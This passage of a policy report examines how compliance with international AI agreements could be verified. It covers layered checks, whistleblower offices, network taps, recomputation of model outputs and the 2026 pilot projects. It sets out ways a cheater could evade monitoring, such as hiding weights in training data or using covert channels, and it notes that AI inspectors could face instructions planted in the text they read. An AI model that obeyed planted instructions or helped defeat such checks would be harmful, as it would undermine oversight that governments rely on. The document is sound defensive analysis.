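| Trust in its advanced chips | Research, because the problem is open |

Some of these steps have to happen in order. Engineers must design a recording device and attack it before factories mass-produce it. Governments must choose a site before they build the data center, and finish testing its security before anyone sends it real secrets. But work on the device and the data center can run in parallel, while other teams write the tests. The devices can start recording before the shared data center opens, because the inspected party keeps the full data and can submit it later.

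The first trustworthy verdict therefore has to wait for whichever project finishes last, the recording hardware or the shared data center. Harack and colleagues estimate that the recording hardware, the easier of the two, would take several months. They give no estimate for the shared data center and are unsure whether anyone can build it at all. They also note that no civilian AI data center is believed to be secure against a capable state, and that reaching this level of security would take years of intense work.

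The estimate is a judgment. The report is based on a literature review and informal conversations among experts, and it doesn't add up how long each step would take. Its main analogy is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for which engineers started developing verification equipment years before the signing. That is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't support a short estimate.

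The estimate is also not fully independent of the ones in the previous section, because Aaron Scher and Onni Aarne, who co-wrote those, are among the 27 authors here. The similarity between the estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate groups.

Checks on low-sensitivity commercial data at a few sites could plausibly be ready in one year. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already makes such checks possible on a limited scale. High-security verification depends on a shared data center that nobody yet knows how to secure, so governments that want it should plan for five years rather than one to three. They should fund research on that data center first, because the whole scheme would fail without it.

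### What is verifiable now, and what more time won't fix

Some agreements don't need any of this equipment. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify deals to share knowledge about AI risks, transfer AI chips or pool resources in a joint project. These resemble older deals like the European Coal and Steel Community. The main limit on sharing knowledge or chips is whether the sender can tolerate the risk that the recipient will misuse them. But none of these deals would show whether a rival was secretly training a forbidden model in its own data centers.

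A shared system for detecting and stopping AI emergencies cannot be verified today, and the authors rate it only "maybe" verifiable after five years of work. Much of the difficulty is political. An enemy could use an off switch for a country's AI as a weapon, and if every government could veto its use, the switch might never work in an emergency.

Military data centers raise another problem, because armies don't want rivals to know where their computers are. One proposal is to put AI chips in sealed shipping containers, which both sides would inspect before the owner moved them to secret locations. The containers would keep reporting through the owner's network. But a rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and work out each container's position from when its sensors registered the event. Shielding and less precise sensors might prevent this, but the idea is still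 speculative.

Rules on AI in mobile weapons are the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues rate their verifiability as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years. A drone's owner could replace its software hours after inspectors approved it. If the treaty required a human to give the order to fire, a distant computer could send the signal instead. The army could log everything the drone did and let a neutral body examine the log after the war, but many rivals wouldn't want to wait that long. Closer inspection would be faster, but almost any detail of a weapon's design can help an enemy defeat it, so armies have good reason to refuse such inspection however mature the inspection equipment becomes.

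## Six layers of checks and the testing they still need

In their RAND paper, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks rather than relying on a shared data center alone, so that a cheater would have to get past every layer. They drew on published research and interviews with 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and AI policy.

| Layer | How it would expose a cheater | Could it start soon? |
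|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip signs a record of the work it did | No, today's features are probably too weak |
| Network taps | Devices copy the traffic between chips, and trusted computers compare it with the declared work | No, the analysis is an unsolved problem |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use or heat, and trusted computers check that the declared work accounts for it | No, the estimates are too rough |
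| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations to the verifier | Yes |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Yes |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Yes, governments already do this |

The paper lists open problems but gives no date by which the layers would be ready, although its authors considered how long each check would take to research and install. The few time spans they mention concern routine operation. For example, a company might submit declarations every few months or every few days.

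The paper therefore can't support an estimate of one year or five. It suggests a rough order, with the personnel layers first, then devices added to existing chips, and more secure chips last. Nobody can set a firm date for the technical layers, because some depend on research that might fail.

### The weakest check sets the odds

A verifier needs to establish four things:

1. The company really did the work it declared.
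2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared data centers did no other large-scale work.
4. There is no large stock of covert compute.

Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will attack whichever of these is easiest to fake. Suppose a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data center. A sensible cheater builds the hidden data center, so the real chance of detection is 20%, and better monitoring devices in the declared buildings wouldn't raise it.

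Whistleblowers could report any of the four kinds of violation, but network taps can't find covert compute. To complete the technical layers, the authors add other measures against covert compute, such as tracking random samples of chips from the factory to the scrapyard, or building locks into chips or servers so that they refuse to run forbidden work. The locks only help once inspectors have found the factories that make chips and perhaps the older chips already in use. Inspectors would probably find those with satellite images and human sources, so the authors count the locks as only partly independent of the other layers.

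### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

The personnel layers rely on secrets being hard to keep among many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centers.

An employee under surveillance can't safely email a foreign inspector. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to an office that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something.

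Suppose an engineer's team used 6,000 chips last month, but her employer declared 2,000. At the office, she reads the declaration, which her employer has loaded onto a laptop. Representatives of both sides supervise her but can't see the screen. She reports that the number is wrong, without revealing any code. The verifier also takes a hash commitment from the laptop to check that the employer showed its staff and the verifier the same declaration.

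Rewards could encourage whistleblowers, and a treaty could also offer them asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their tips lead to, and it awarded about $600 million in 2023.

Interviews could catch even people who don't intend to reveal anything, because a group that has agreed on a lie may struggle to keep the details consistent. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but the authors advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies have the big advantage of not needing the inspected party's cooperation, but other countries can't easily check their findings.

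None of this requires new technology. I expect a basic program could start within months of an agreement, if both governments allowed private meetings with staff. I am much less sure how well it would work, because a government could give the forbidden project to a small group of loyal people, keep them under watch and tell everyone else as little as possible.

AI may also reduce the number of people who need to know about a secret project. If AI systems do most of the research, the project needs fewer researchers, though it still needs leaders and people to build and maintain the data center. The paper mentions training the AI systems used as engineers to report violations. A cheater could remove that behavior, but whoever removed it would be another potential witness.

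### What the technical layers are waiting for

The chip layer needs security features that expert attackers can't defeat, and leading manufacturers would have to adopt them. It also needs software that can identify a model and its data in a chip's memory even when the owner has disguised them. Existing security features have a mixed record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Engineers can fix some flaws with an update, but flaws in the circuits are permanent. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The world now has about five times that many frontier chips.

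The main research problem for network taps is showing that the recorded traffic could only have come from the declared work. The taps and sensors both need small, secure computing clusters where trusted chips can analyze the evidence, which brings back part of the problem of the shared data center.

Analog sensors have a different difficulty. A meter can show how many hours the chips were running, but AI chips can work at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of their theoretical speed. One way to check for undeclared work is to calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

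chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (a chip's peak operations per hour × assumed efficiency)

Suppose the meters show 1 million chip-hours, and the declared work would take 900,000 at 50% efficiency, leaving 100,000 unaccounted for. If the verifier assumes 40% efficiency, the declared work would take 1,125,000 chip-hours, and none seem unaccounted for. If it assumes 60%, the work would take only 750,000, and a quarter of the metered chip-hours look suspicious. The verifier needs a good estimate of efficiency to avoid both overlooking cheaters and accusing honest companies.

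Researchers can improve this estimate by modeling how particular chips run particular programs. They can also compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce. But they would have to test whether a cheater could imitate that pattern while doing something else.

### Pilots, then red teams, then factories

Baker and colleagues recommend starting with development and pilot projects. The best available red teams would then attack the results, perhaps in an international competition run by the US standards agency NIST or with help from intelligence agencies. Manufacture and adoption would come last.

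This order is meant to save the limited time of top red teams and manufacturers. One hardware security academic said that perhaps a handful of American groups are very good at attacking hardware, and estimated that the country has 100 to 200 researchers in the field, including graduate students. Another estimated that Europe has at least 200. If one of the best groups spends three months attacking an early prototype, it will find many faults that the designers or an ordinary security company could have found. The designers will then change the prototype, and some of the group's work will no longer apply.

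Open designs would also save time. One interviewee said that a hardware security laboratory does 90% of its red-team work on open-source systems, because they are easier to study and their developers are more willing to make changes.

Overlapping the steps could shorten the program. Suppose the pilot takes 12 months, red-team testing takes six and manufacture takes 12. Done in order, they take 30 months. If manufacture starts alongside red-team testing, the program takes 24 months, provided the device passes.

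Now suppose the red team finds a flaw at the end of its testing that requires new hardware, and the redesign takes six months. Both programs then take at least 36 months, plus any further testing. The program that overlapped the steps is no later than the other, but it has made six months' worth of devices it can't use. If an agreement is urgent, risking that waste could be reasonable for a cheap sensor, but it would be a bad gamble for a new AI chip.

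There is also a political risk that governments with a warehouse full of flawed devices will be tempted to install them anyway. They could avoid this by overlapping only the work that doesn't depend on the final design, such as hiring inspectors, setting up whistleblower offices and preparing buildings. Ordinary security testers could also attack the early prototypes, leaving the few top teams for the version the designers think is finished.

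### A few million dollars and a few dozen people

Baker and colleagues found that most of the problems on their list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They reported that FlexHEG, the security module design described earlier, received $4.1 million in grants during 2024. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), the funders were Jaan Tallinn, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, $4.1 million would pay for about 16 researchers for one year.

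Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* announced a larger round in 2025, with an expected total of $2 million to $10 million for work such as prototypes that check a chip's location or limit its data connections. On the same assumption, that would pay for eight to 40 people for a year.

For 2026, individual grants are easier to find than totals. Longview gave two engineering professors $500,000 to study whether voltage regulators inside chips could serve as sensors for checking AI work, according to the University of Rochester's *New Funding* (2026). The UK research agency ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program funds tools for producing software that is mathematically proven to work as intended. The program's applications are in cybersecurity, but similar tools could help secure the software in monitoring devices.

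There is no reliable count of staff either. Cankaya's undated essay *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people attended a two-day workshop on verification in Berkeley, and describes the field as "still tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding." The field was short of chip designers, network engineers, cryptographers and people who know how to negotiate treaties. Cankaya also reported that China had essentially no community working on treaty verification, which is a serious gap if Chinese experts are to trust the equipment.

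In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended a larger effort that would include a verification consortium, shared hardware for testing, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data center. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would help lead the consortium. The think tank also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all of its work, not only verification.

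Hiring inspectors will be another problem. International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Uppsala University (2026). At $500,000 each, 200 engineers would cost $100 million a year, more than the budget proposed for CAISI.

The computer security industry is far larger than this field, but it mostly works on different problems. Its customers can usually trust somebody, such as the chip's designer. Under a treaty, the designer, the factory, the cloud provider and the user might all be cheating together. Many of the security experts who spoke to Baker and colleagues said this differs from the threats they usually consider.

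Because of that difference, much of the necessary research has no commercial customer. A company that trusts its chip's built-in counters has no reason to pay for an outside sensor that estimates the same number, and a company that writes its own training code doesn't need a tool to check whether the code is deceptive. Commercial work on secure chips will still help, but governments or charities will probably have to pay for the rest.

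### Can several weak layers replace one strong tool?

If the layers fail independently, several weak ones can together make detection likely. With *n* layers that each have a probability *p* of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For six layers at 30% each, that is about 88%.

But suppose one small, loyal team can defeat all three personnel layers, and one trick can defeat all three technical layers. The six layers then work like two, and the chance of detection falls to 51%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Under the deterrence rule described earlier, 51% is more than enough to deter a state that would gain 10 by cheating and lose 100 if caught. If the state would gain 80 instead, 51% is far too low, but 88% would be enough.

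There is some evidence for independence. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several approvals and becomes known to many people in the company. A government that sabotaged a chip to defeat the technical layers would therefore create more potential whistleblowers. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors already combine imperfect evidence by comparing what a country reports with what they find on site and with other sources, such as news reports and trade data.

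However, the technical layers share a weakness. Suppose a company trains a forbidden model and wants to pretend it came from an approved training run. It hides the finished weights in the "training data" and writes code that copies them into the model. A verifier who reruns the code gets the same model, and a secure chip would correctly certify that this code and data produced it. The company can also add pointless calculations to the code so that the declared work seems to account for all the power the chips used.

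The verifier could look for code that doesn't resemble normal training, or require the training data to be in random order. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defenses. Random ordering also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

Some layers interfere with one another. Confidential computing can encrypt the traffic a network tap has to read, so the inspected party would have to share the keys with a trusted computer or turn the encryption off. Stronger security around AI models would also make it harder for intelligence agencies to hack in and look for violations.

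If training needed fewer chips, several layers would weaken at once, because a smaller violation is easier to hide within the technical checks' margins of error. If a cheater could train a dangerous model on thousands of scattered consumer devices, checks on AI chips would miss it altogether. Such a network would probably need many accomplices, so whistleblowers might still expose it, unless AI had replaced most of the accomplices.

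I think several imperfect layers could support an early agreement on very large training runs, where a cheater needs many chips and people. They couldn't replace a finished high-security tool if a small violation would be disastrous. The personnel layers could give engineers some time to finish the technical ones, but that time will shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

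## Recording network traffic and re-running samples: designs and 2026 pilots

Engineers are already building one of those technical layers, which combines network taps with recomputation. The most detailed design is in Cankaya's system overview, a draft that Cankaya asks readers to check for mistakes. Deployment in weeks or months is a requirement for the design, not a forecast, and the draft doesn't estimate when the design will be finished.

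Cankaya would put the taps on the cables that connect each pod of up to a few hundred chips to everything outside it. These cables carry requests and answers as text, and a computer can check whether a particular model would have given a particular answer. Baker and colleagues considered the analysis of tapped traffic an unsolved problem, but they were thinking of traffic between chips, which is mostly long lists of numbers, and Cankaya would tap little of it.

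### Recording the traffic

For example, a pod might be permitted to run only Model A. A customer's request arrives on the pod's fiber-optic cable, and the answer leaves on the same cable a few seconds later. A splitter, little more than fused glass fibers, sends a copy of the light to the tap.

The tap receives a stream of small packets of data, in which requests are mixed with file transfers, maintenance sessions and other customers' work. It can't identify the requests, so it divides the whole stream into batches and computes a fingerprint of each one. Its few functions are fixed in its circuits, so it can't run software or interpret the packets' contents, which leaves a hacker very little to attack.

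The fingerprints go to the verifier, and a second splitter gives the inspected party an identical copy. The inspected party has its own recording of the traffic, so it can compute the same fingerprints and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The tap doesn't add timestamps, because a dishonest tap could hide stolen data in their last digits. Instead, each side records when each fingerprint arrives.

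The inspected party keeps the recording, or enough information to recreate it exactly. It also writes a manifest listing what each stretch of traffic contained, with entries such as "fingerprints 50,000 to 50,400: answer to request 4,071." Without a manifest, a random stretch of traffic might contain half an answer and part of a software update. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the later check will expose a false entry.

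### Re-running a sample

Some weeks later, the verifier randomly picks the answer to request 4,071 to check. The check happens in an audit room, a small group of computers inside the inspected party's data center. Unlike the shared data center that Harack and colleagues describe, the audit room doesn't require the evidence to leave the site, even in encrypted form.

1. The verifier sends in the fingerprints it wants to check, over a cable that carries signals only inward.
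2. The inspected party supplies the recorded traffic, the matching part of the manifest and technical details such as software versions.
3. At least three separate systems receive this data. The inspected party trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each system recomputes the fingerprints and reassembles the request and the answer.
4. Each system runs Model A on the request again and compares the output with the recorded answer.
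5. Each system checks the work against the treaty's rules, such as whether Model A is on the approved list and whether the customer used it for something forbidden.
6. If the verdicts agree, a short result leaves the room, and both governments receive it.

If the inspected party doesn't produce a recording that matches the fingerprints, it fails the check outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate. If the systems give different results from one another, nothing leaves the room.

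A dishonest verifier could exploit that last rule in the same way as a hidden test, by making its system disagree whenever the data mentioned a particular secret project. Each such failure can leak one bit, so the governments would agree in advance on how many failures to allow before investigating.

Step 5 is the hardest to automate. A computer can easily check whether a model is on a list, but deciding whether an answer helped someone commit fraud takes judgment. Cankaya suggests AI inspectors, which would read the records and give a verdict. Hausenloy and Li built an early one using Anthropic's model Claude. It used measurements such as power use and temperature to classify work as training or inference and to classify models by size. An inspector that reads customers' text would also have to resist any instructions that a cheater had planted there.

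The verifier can re-inspect old recordings with better software for as long as the inspected party keeps them, so a cheater has to evade later software as well as the software in use at the time.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

The designs in earlier sections all face the problem of proving to one government that a chip from the other's supply chain is safe. Cankaya recommends that researchers mostly stop trying to do this for complex chips. Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on mutually trusted electronics for three decades, but according to the draft they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

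Each side brings its own equipment and watches everything the other side's equipment sends. For example, the verifier supplies the tap and therefore trusts it. The inspected party doesn't trust the tap, but can compare every fingerprint it sends with its own calculation.

A compromised tap could still hide a message in the light itself, for instance by slightly changing its color or timing. So the inspected party adds a relay, which converts the light into an electrical signal and then into fresh light, sent at times the inspected party chooses. The relay could change the fingerprints, so another splitter returns a copy of its output to the verifier's device, which compares it with what the tap sent.

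*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a University of Oxford paper, applies the same principle to the tap. Several processors double-check the fingerprints before the tap sends them, and none relies on the others being trustworthy.

Both sides need to trust only the splitters, the one-way connections and the enclosures that stop anyone from bypassing them. None of these parts does any computing. An inspector can examine fused glass under a microscope, or unplug a part without warning and take it to a laboratory.

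The audit room is more difficult because re-running a large model takes powerful AI chips, which nobody can fully inspect. Cankaya splits the job between a small, simple device, which each side builds for itself, and an untrusted powerful chip. The device holds the recorded answer, sends the request and the model to the chip, and then compares the chip's output with the recorded answer. The chip never receives the recorded answer, so it can't copy it. A Chinese inspector could therefore use an Nvidia chip controlled by a Chinese device.

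This approach removes some of the slowest steps from the schedule. Governments don't have to wait years for secure AI chips to replace the old ones, or for researchers to find a way to prove that a complex chip is free of sabotage. They also don't have to agree on a neutral country for a shared data center.

There would also be fewer places to install equipment. A data center with 200,000 chips has 25,000 servers if each holds eight chips, and every server would need a security module. If the chips sit in pods of 200, there are only 1,000 pods to tap.

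The design needs a lot of physical security. Cankaya doesn't think anyone will soon make a seal that reliably resists a capable government, so guards, cameras or sensors would have to watch the equipment continuously. The audit room needs the strictest protection because a leak of even a few bits to the verifier could matter. Its equipment may fill only three racks, which makes it easier to guard than a whole data center. But a country with 50 monitored data centers would need 50 such rooms, and its secrets could leak from any that was badly guarded. Sharing a few rooms among the data centers would reduce that risk but require moving evidence between sites.

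### How many records to check

The sampling formula from the first section also gives the chance of catching at least one violation, 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, where *f* is the share of records that break the rules and *n* is the number of records checked.

| Records checked | Chance of catching a 1% violation rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
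| 1,000 | More than 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

These figures are the same for a data center of any size, but a small share of a large data center's requests can still be a lot of computation. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that handle 17 billion requests a day. If a cheater misuses one million of those requests, *f* is about 0.006%, and 10,000 checks have a 44% chance of catching it that day. If the cheating and the checks continue at that rate for a week, the chance rises to 98%.

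Sampling is therefore good at catching sustained cheating but nearly useless for catching a single disastrous violation. If one of the 17 billion answers explained how to make a dangerous virus, 10,000 random checks would have about a one in 1.7 million chance of including it.

The formula also assumes that the check detects every violation it examines. If an AI inspector detects only half of them, the chance of catching a 1% violation rate with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%, and the verifier needs about 600 checks to get back to 95%.

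Records also differ in size, so a cheater could put most of the forbidden work into a few very long requests. These would make up a tiny share of the records but a large share of the computing. The verifier should therefore make each record's chance of being sampled proportional to the computing it used. Cankaya would go further and let the verifier sample individual forward passes. A forward pass is one trip of the data through the model, and a model typically needs one for each token, or piece of a word, that it writes.

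### Work that leaves no record

Even 10,000 successful checks give no information about secret work whose results never cross a tapped cable.

Cankaya's first defense is to make it hard for a cheater to get the results out. The inspected party must be able to explain the data that leaves a pod as the product of declared work. A device on the cable, called an active warden, rewrites packet details that could carry hidden messages. The cheater could still try to send results by radio, sound or small fluctuations on the power line. Enclosures, filters and jammers would reduce these signals. Cankaya aims to keep such leaks below the kilobit-per-second range, since eliminating them would be much harder.

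At a leak rate of one kilobit per second, a model with 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about 25 years to smuggle out. But the same leak could carry about 1.8 million words of text a day, so a cheater could run a forbidden model inside the pod to do secret research and send out its conclusions. The limit on leaks is therefore much better at stopping the theft or export of a model than at stopping secret inference.

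Power monitoring can also help, although Baker and colleagues found that it is hard to estimate how much power the declared work should have used. Recomputation improves this estimate because an exact re-run can confirm how many requests the chips processed together and how they divided the work.

Memory checks look for the forbidden model itself, which has to be stored somewhere. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random numbers, which can't be compressed, then asks for the numbers at random positions. A machine that has kept space for a hidden model can't hold all the numbers. It could fetch the missing ones from another server, but that would take one to two microseconds, at least ten times as long as the roughly 100 nanoseconds local memory takes.

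Once the verifier has filled the memory, it knows that nothing else is stored there, and the operator can load the approved model. Cankaya estimates that clearing a whole pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and clearing its storage drives would take hours. The operator would lose that time whenever the verifier repeated the check. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody had yet shown that a device on the network could tell one server's memory from another's by timing the replies. The alternative is to disconnect the machines from one another during the check.

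Neither method helps with covert compute.

### Why a re-run can give a different answer

AI chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, suppose a computer that keeps only three significant digits has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

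A chip running a large model does many additions, and it may change their order depending on how many requests it is processing together. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times.

The model uses these numbers to choose the next token. A tiny difference usually has no effect, but if two tokens are almost tied, the re-run may choose the other one, and the rest of the answer can then differ too. A verifier who only compared the two texts would then accuse an honest company of cheating.

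A comparison method called DiFR avoids this by giving the model the recorded answer. At each position, the verifier's computer calculates which token the model would choose next, given the recorded text up to that point and the same random numbers. A near-tie at one position therefore can't affect the comparison at later positions. The computer can also process the whole answer at once, which is much faster than generating it again one token at a time.

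DiFR then scores how far each recorded token is from the one the approved model produces in the re-run. Differences are rare and small if the company used that model as approved, and larger and more frequent if it used another model or a compressed copy.

*DiFR* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, tested it on models that had been secretly compressed to four bits per weight, a common way to make inference cheaper. With 300 tokens each from an uncompressed and a compressed model, the method gave the compressed one a higher suspicion score more than 99.9% of the time. A second version, which also records a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, did as well with only two tokens.

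This is accurate enough to be useful, but a treaty would involve many checks. If a verifier checked 10,000 honest records a day and 0.01% of them failed, it would get an average of one false alarm a day. Any tolerance for small differences also lets a cheater hide some data in the choice between nearly tied tokens.

Exact re-runs would solve both problems. Cankaya's bit-exact method, mentioned in the first section, requires the company to record the type of chip, the model's exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and the company can record it as a single number. The verifier can then imitate the original rounding on a different kind of chip.

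Cankaya demonstrated the method on Qwen3 4B, a small model with about four billion weights, using software not yet optimized for speed. Until the software is faster, a verifier could use DiFR for most checks and exact re-runs only for suspicious cases.

### Training is much harder to check

For inference, a pod can be small because all the chips that work on a request are close together. A training run may use a whole data center, so the verifier must either treat the entire data center as one pod, without seeing what happens inside it, or tap the much faster cables that connect the chips.

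Training can generate far more network traffic than a model's answers do. An answer of 1,000 words is about six kilobytes of text. When many chips train a model with 100 billion weights, they may have to exchange an adjustment for every weight after each batch of data. At two bytes per adjustment, that is 200 gigabytes, more than 30 million times the size of the answer. Cankaya expects that taps on the cables between these chips would have to record only random samples of the traffic. Amodo is testing whether simple splitters work reliably at the data rates of such cables.

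Sampling is also less efficient for training than for inference. Suppose a company saves 100 checkpoints at equal intervals during a run. To check one stretch, the verifier loads a checkpoint and repeats all the work up to the next one, which takes 1% of the run's computing. Checking ten stretches takes 10%, and if the company cheated in only one stretch, the verifier has just a 10% chance of finding it. In the inference example, the verifier could re-run 10,000 requests using less than a millionth of the day's computing.

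More frequent checkpoints would reduce the computation needed for each check, but the company would have to store many more copies of a very large model. Rounding differences are also a bigger problem in training than in inference because each training step builds on the last. These difficulties are a good reason to verify inference first and audit finished models until the tools for verifying training are ready.

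### Mathematical proofs instead of an audit room

Cankaya's alternative to the audit room is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The inspected party could prove that the approved model gives the recorded answer when run on the recorded request. The verifier would check the proof on its own computer, and none of its equipment would handle the inspected party's secrets.

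Generating the proofs takes far more computing than the work they verify. An early system, ZKML, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores for a model with just 81 million weights. A later one, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip for a model with 13 billion weights processing 2,048 tokens of text, a rate of about 108 proofs a day.

Because the verifier needs only a sample, this may already be fast enough in some cases. With 100 chips, the inspected party could produce almost 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. In a data center with 200,000 chips, those 100 chips would be only 0.05% of the total.

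Cankaya estimates that each proof for a model 100 times larger would take ten times as much computation, so the same assurance would take 1,000 chips. This assumes that the computation needed keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests, which is uncertain for models so much larger than the ones tested.

Another difficulty is that current proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions, so the two can give slightly different results. Imitating the chip's rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem. Most systems also require the company to publish the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which the company may want to keep secret.

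Governments that need a system soon should build audit rooms first rather than wait for these problems to be solved. They can replace the rooms if the proofs improve. The taps and fingerprints would stay the same, and the new proofs could also be used on old records.

### The pilots in 2026

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps and DiFR on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. This is the closest real counterpart to Cankaya's design. The company is also working on power analysis, memory wiping and better taps. Its announcement doesn't give a completion date.

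Lucid Computing's project is larger in scope but also uses very little hardware. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute. The servers would run real work while attackers tried to defeat the monitoring. Lucid allots 18 months, so the project will end in the first half of 2028 if it began in the second half of 2026.

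The first version of the system is meant to verify where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. It uses signed reports from the chips' confidential computing features, along with power readings and a summary of the network traffic. It doesn't keep the full traffic or re-run any work. Lucid plans to develop recomputation separately and have red teams attack it at its partners' sites.

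So even a complete success in the first round would show only that one red team failed to defeat a system based on commercial security features, not that Cankaya's system works. A rival government would still have to trust the companies that made the chips.

The red team's independence is probably the most valuable part of the project. Lucid can't review the institute's test plan in advance, and the two agreed before testing to publish the results, including failures. The red team will try to forge the chips' reports, falsify power readings, send data through hidden channels and tamper with the equipment.

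Lucid's document sets targets rather than reporting results. The system should detect when someone moves a chip without permission and when network traffic exceeds the agreed limit. It should also use the chips' power consumption to estimate how much computing they did, to within 10%. Lucid has to fix every serious vulnerability found in the tests.

That last target is reasonable for a pilot but would be too loose for a treaty. In a test with 16 chips, a 10% error equals the work of one or two chips. If all the estimates in a data center with 200,000 chips were off by 10% in the same direction, a cheater could hide the work of 20,000 chips.

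Researchers without a site of their own can also apply to use a cage in a commercial data center in Sunnyvale, California. Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers free access to those who promise to publish their findings. The cage has one cabinet installed, and Lucid doesn't guarantee that AI chips will be available.

### From two servers to 200,000 chips

Lucid says its pilot "is not a treaty-grade verification stack." A data center with 200,000 chips is 12,500 times the size of its test system, and Lucid says nobody has solved the problem of scaling up from two servers to 100,000 chips. It expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices and confirming that crews have installed each one correctly.

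In its assessment of the field, which Lucid summarizes, Amodo found significant progress on the algorithms. But it rated three other areas as not on track: the security of the computers that re-run the work, the checks on installed taps, and the physical security of the sites. Red-team testing of recomputation had not started.

Cankaya's draft shows a similar gap between parts that suppliers already sell and parts that someone still has to develop:

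| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Splitters and ordinary network taps | On sale. The Frankfurt stock exchange used 60 devices to copy and record its traffic |
| Taps that compute fingerprints in fixed circuits | Research mostly done, but Cankaya knew of no commercial product |
| Active wardens | Researchers built one from a programmable network switch, but nobody has built the fixed-circuit version a treaty would need |
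| High-security power-line filters | On sale, but workers assemble and test them mostly by hand |
| Exact re-runs | Demonstrated on a small model |
| Audit room | A design based on existing components, which still needs engineering and red-team testing |

The pilots could also measure how much traffic data centers send. Cankaya's cost estimate for the taps assumes that total traffic is no more than 100 times the volume of the requests and answers. If it is much more than that, the taps and storage will cost more. Engineers also need to find out how much of the other traffic they can reproduce exactly, because data could be hidden in the rest.

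Installing a finished system at a few sites could take only weeks or months, but the system isn't finished. Suppose Lucid's project ends in early 2028 and by then its red teams have attacked a working recomputation system. If fixing the flaws and testing again takes a year, and manufacture and installation take another six months, the first large data centers would be ready in the second half of 2029. That would be nearly three years from now, and the system would cover only inference. A government could shorten this by paying for several pilots at once and ordering the simple parts early. But so far the recomputation pilot runs on a single rack and hasn't faced a serious attack.

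## Starting with simpler or weaker checks: Plan A and compute audits

Governments may want to act before anyone has finished a recomputation system and defended it against a serious attack. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published two proposals that could start with simpler or weaker checks. Plan A is a proposed agreement between the US and China that would begin by checking only that data centers run approved models, and would add checks on training later. Under the other proposal, AI companies would log what their chips do and auditors would check the logs.

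### Plan A's one to two years

Plan A is the path recommended in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project. In Plan A, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way). They make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that the scenario's authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening.

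Under the agreement described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), both governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. They would then move nearly all of them into licensed data centers, called whitesites, which the other side could audit.

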